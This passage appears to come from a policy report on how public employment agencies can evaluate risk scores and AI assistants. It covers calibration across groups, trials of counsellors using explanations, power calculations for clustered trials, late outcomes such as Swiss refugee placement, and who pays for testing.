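Most high ratings for recent trainees are wrong, but the office would do better to warn counsellors about this than to stop rating the group. Of the recent trainees with a high rating, 40 in 100 stayed out of work, which may still be far more than among claimants in general. A fixed limit on errors would suspend the tool for them anyway, so the condition for suspension instead compares how often people with a high rating stay out of work with how often everyone else does.

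Reporting one figure for each group is also not enough. In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024), the risk scores for Swiss jobseekers were about equally well calibrated for men and women, meaning that a given score implied roughly the same risk for both. Yet the model predicted long-term unemployment for a larger share of women than men, by 11.6 percentage points. A manager who checked only calibration would miss this difference, which could affect who gets places on a programme.

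The record of changes can't rely on outcomes alone, because the newest year-long outcomes are for ratings made a year ago. The manager also needs figures that change immediately, such as the share of claimants rated high, the share of empty fields in the data and the number of overrides. In Allegheny, a sudden rise in zeros would have been a reason to look for a fault.

Language-model assistants need further checks because the same model can answer differently depending on how the agency sets it up. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. All eight had similar accuracy when measured against human coders, between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different topics from different set-ups. On questions about public lands, 92% of the model's labels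 differed from the human coders' labels, which the overall accuracy figures don't show.

Yorke also shows how an evaluator can improve a result without improving the system. When she kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no label had changed. A single rule for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer flagged 0.9% of answers under one set-up and 41.0% under another, though part of that range may come from how she extracted the confidence scores. A manager who hears that staff review all uncertain answers should therefore ask how many answers they review.

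She proposes a short assurance record to go with any such system. It would state the intended use and why mistakes matter there, the version and set-up tested, any cases the evaluator excluded, and the results for individual cases as well as the average. It would also state the rule for human review, who is responsible, what would trigger further action, and what nobody had tested. Her experiment covers one task and one model, but an agency could keep the record with very little effort.

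Error rates by type of case would also help supervisors decide which decisions to review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve students and researchers had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking everything again themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They then turned to unusual answers and to those with full marks or none, guessing that the system would do worst there. One of the twelve design considerations from the study's workshops is to show what the system is good and bad at, for example through its average certainty on each type of exercise. None of the participants were officials, and their designs were paper mock-ups, so nobody knows whether they would help anyone catch more errors.

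### Testing the explanation

An agency could start with its own counsellors and closed cases whose outcomes it knows. It would randomly assign the counsellors to three groups, which would judge the same cases with no AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and the explanation. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the explanation. The group without AI is needed because an explanation could undo some of the harm of a bad recommendation and still leave counsellors judging cases worse than they would have without the recommendation. In the Colorado trial, this kind of comparison showed how well adjudicators did unaided.

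The trial cases have to include wrong recommendations, preferably ones the tool has made in practice. Someone also has to play the claimant, or at least answer questions from a script. Otherwise, a counsellor who reads that the model has no data on job offers has nobody to ask about them, and a note that would help in real interviews will appear to have no effect.

The agency would then report two rates, the share of right advice that counsellors followed and the share of wrong advice they overrode. It can use both to estimate how accurate counsellors would be at the tool's real error rate. Suppose that half the test recommendations are wrong, and that counsellors follow 90% of the right ones and override 60% of the wrong ones. They would score 75% on the test, but 84% in an office where the tool is right 80% of the time. This estimate assumes that people behave the same way when mistakes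 are rarer, which is doubtful, so the test should stay close to the real error rate where it can. If a tool is wrong 38% of the time, the test doesn't need any added mistakes.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a similar test, in which overseers work for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them accurately. The agency should also write down its main measure and pass mark before it sees any results. The paper warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the auditor accepts a justification written afterwards.

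Surveys can't replace these measures. All eight adjudicators in Colorado found their assistant useful, but reviewers had no clear preference for the questions the adjudicators wrote with it. Staff can also trust or understand a recommendation that is wrong. An agency should still ask staff what they think, because a counsellor who finds a display tiresome will stop looking at it. Faas and colleagues' participants reported boredom, tiredness and stress. Survey answers can help show why an explanation failed, but they should not count towards a pass.

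### How many counsellors, and in how many offices

In a test on closed cases, the agency can assign counsellors individually. In a live trial it may have to assign whole job centres, either because the software allows nothing else or because colleagues would tell each other what they had seen. Since results within a centre tend to be alike, each extra counsellor there adds less information than one somewhere else would. The usual correction is the design effect:

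design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of counsellors in each centre, and ρ is the within-centre correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between centres. A trial with six centres of 26 counsellors each, about the size of the field experiment described earlier, has 156 counsellors. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 25 × 0.05 = 2.25, so the trial gives as much information as one with about 156 / 2.25 ≈ 69 counsellors whose results are uncorrelated.

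If counsellors' individual accuracy rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial with 156 independent counsellors in two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.5 points. With 69 counsellors, the difference would have to be nearly 7 points for the same chance of detection. Even the 7-point figure is optimistic, because six centres are too few to measure how much centres vary, and real centres differ in size. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the busiest centre handled more than three times as many registrations as the quietest.

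Adding counsellors to the same six centres would help little, because however many the agency recruits, they can never provide more information than 6 / 0.05 = 120 independent counsellors. Spreading the original 156 over 26 centres, with six in each, would reduce the design effect to 1.25 and provide as much information as about 125 independent counsellors.

The trial also needs nearly 100 wrong recommendations in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share that counsellors override, even if every decision is independent. That takes about 260 ratings per group with a tool that is wrong 38% of the time, but about 2,000 with one that is wrong 5% of the time. A closed-case test of the invented tool is easily feasible. If 40 counsellors in each group judged twelve high ratings at 20 minutes a case, each of the two groups with recommendations would see about 180 wrong ones. That leaves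 some margin, which is needed because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

A live trial could avoid the problem of centres by assigning claimants at random. Unemployment offices can do this on a large scale. In *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (2026), the state chose about 150 new claimants at random each week for a compulsory meeting with a job coach, until it had 11,700 in that group and 11,849 in the comparison group. That trial did not test explanations, which counsellors can remember from one claimant to the next. A counsellor who reads that the tool is often wrong about recent trainees will remember it when the next trainee arrives without an explanation, so the trial will understate the explanation's effect. A note about one claimant's missing records carries over much less, so an agency could randomise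 claimants to test such notes and whole centres to test explanations that give error rates.

### Outcomes that come late or not at all

Swiss officials waited three years to learn whether an algorithm helped them place refugees. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers about 2,000 cases. For each case, the placement officer received a recommended canton (a Swiss region), chosen either by an algorithm that predicted employment or by a random draw within the same quotas. The officers made the final decision without knowing how the recommended canton had been chosen.

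For the first year, employment in the two groups was almost identical. After three years, an adult was in work in 47.7% of the other group's cases, and the share was 5.2 percentage points higher in the algorithm's group (95% interval 1.1 to 9.2 points). The measure the researchers had registered in advance was the share of months in work over the three years. It was 2.2 points higher in the algorithm's group, a difference that was only just significant. If the government had judged the tool after twelve months, it would probably have dropped it.

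Another problem with waiting for trial results is that the agency may be using a different tool, in a different labour market, by the time they arrive. The researchers kept the model's specification fixed so that changes wouldn't confound the trial, even as better methods became available. They had also trained it on data from before the pandemic, and it had no detectable effect for people placed in 2020 or 2021. Agencies therefore have good reason to run the closed-case test before a live trial and to repeat it after each major update.

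Some outcomes never appear, such as whether a claimant on the programme would have found work without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial can compare two groups' mistakes anyway. Suppose each group has 1,000 claimants, of whom 600 get places. Among the 400 who don't, these are the results a year later:

| | Still out of work | Found work |
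|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 150 | 250 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 130 | 270 |

With the explanation, counsellors turned away 20 fewer people who needed help and gave 20 fewer places to people who would have found work unaided. The number of people in each thousand who would have found work unaided, S, is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Counsellors wasted S − 250 places without the explanation and S − 270 with it, so the difference is 20 whatever the value of S. In total, they made 40 fewer mistakes with the explanation.

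The method assumes that the explanation affects claimants only through the decision about the place. If the note of missing facts also led counsellors to give better advice during the interview, some claimants would find work because of that advice, and the comparison would be wrong.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this approach in Dane County, Wisconsin, where they randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge saw a risk assessment. Across nearly 1,900 hearings, seeing the assessment made the judge agree with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions.

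When an agency can't wait for outcomes, it can ask experienced staff to review the decisions, as Colorado did. The reviewers should not know which group a decision came from or what the system recommended, and at least two should judge each case separately. Reviewers assess whether the decision was sound given what the counsellor knew, which for some purposes is more useful than knowing the outcome.

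But reviewers may share the counsellors' mistaken beliefs. If everyone in the service thinks that graduates find work easily, a panel of senior colleagues will approve the same bad overrides. Some cases also have no single right answer. One question in Yorke's experiment was about a women's refuge that was running out of money. The human coders filed it under law and crime, while three of the eight set-ups classified it as social welfare, which seems just as reasonable. An agency should publish how often its reviewers disagreed, and later check some of their verdicts against outcomes.

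### One standard or one for each service

Bell and colleagues think that lessons from Portugal's employment system, which involves counsellors, claimants, policymakers and developers, carry over well to other uses. Yorke expects that different public services may need different standards. Even if they do, they have a practical reason to share measures. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) surveyed more than 100 papers and called for common frameworks so that researchers could build on each other's results. Five years later, an agency still can't easily compare a trial that measured trust with one that measured accuracy.

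The two positions are compatible if the standard fixes the questions and the measures and leaves the answers and pass marks to each service. For example, "what was predicted, and for when" makes sense for a risk score, but for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits it would become "which documents the answer came from, and how recent they are". The pass mark should depend on the consequences of a mistake, since overlooking a child in danger is much worse than offering someone an unnecessary course. The main risk is that a service will choose a pass mark it already meets, which is another reason to make it publish the mark in advance.

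### Better explanations or fewer recommendations

A standard for explanations assumes that the agency should show a recommendation, which Dane County's results give reason to question. If decision-makers do no better with a recommendation than without it, the agency can leave it out instead of explaining it. The test described above would reveal this because it includes a group without AI. An agency could also show recommendations only for some kinds of case, and Ben-Michael and colleagues use trial data to derive rules for choosing which.

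In the Swiss trial, the recommendations improved employment even though the officers did not know whether an algorithm had produced them, so an explanation of the algorithm's reasoning cannot have been responsible. The officers usually followed the recommendation, and they could hardly have checked it, since nobody can work out by hand how thousands of people would fare in 26 cantons. For such a task, evidence that the recommendations work seems more valuable than an explanation of each one, as long as officers can still override a placement for reasons missing from the data, such as a sick relative in another canton. The case for explanations, particularly for the note of missing facts, is stronger when a counsellor meets a claimant in person, because the counsellor can find out a good deal that isn't in the model's data.

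### Who pays for the trials

The closed-case test described above would take 120 counsellors half a day each, or about 12 working weeks of one person's time, plus the work of preparing the cases. A national employment service could easily spare that time, but a county office with nine screeners could not run the test. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes call centres for American food benefits as chronically understaffed, with high turnover and long training times. Managers there would be reluctant to take people off the phones for a study. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* says that such tests need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, whom few agencies employ.

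Suppliers have the money and a reason to want a good result. They could pay for the closed-case test as a condition of selling to the public sector, with an independent body choosing the cases and publishing the results. Live trials are a better use of central government funds, since every agency with a similar tool can learn from them. They cost less where the state already records the outcome, as in the Swiss trial, which used administrative registers. Repeat tests are harder to fund because nobody knows in advance how many there will be. A contract could require the supplier to pay for a new test whenever it changes the model, and the agency to pay when it changes the guidelines or the screen.
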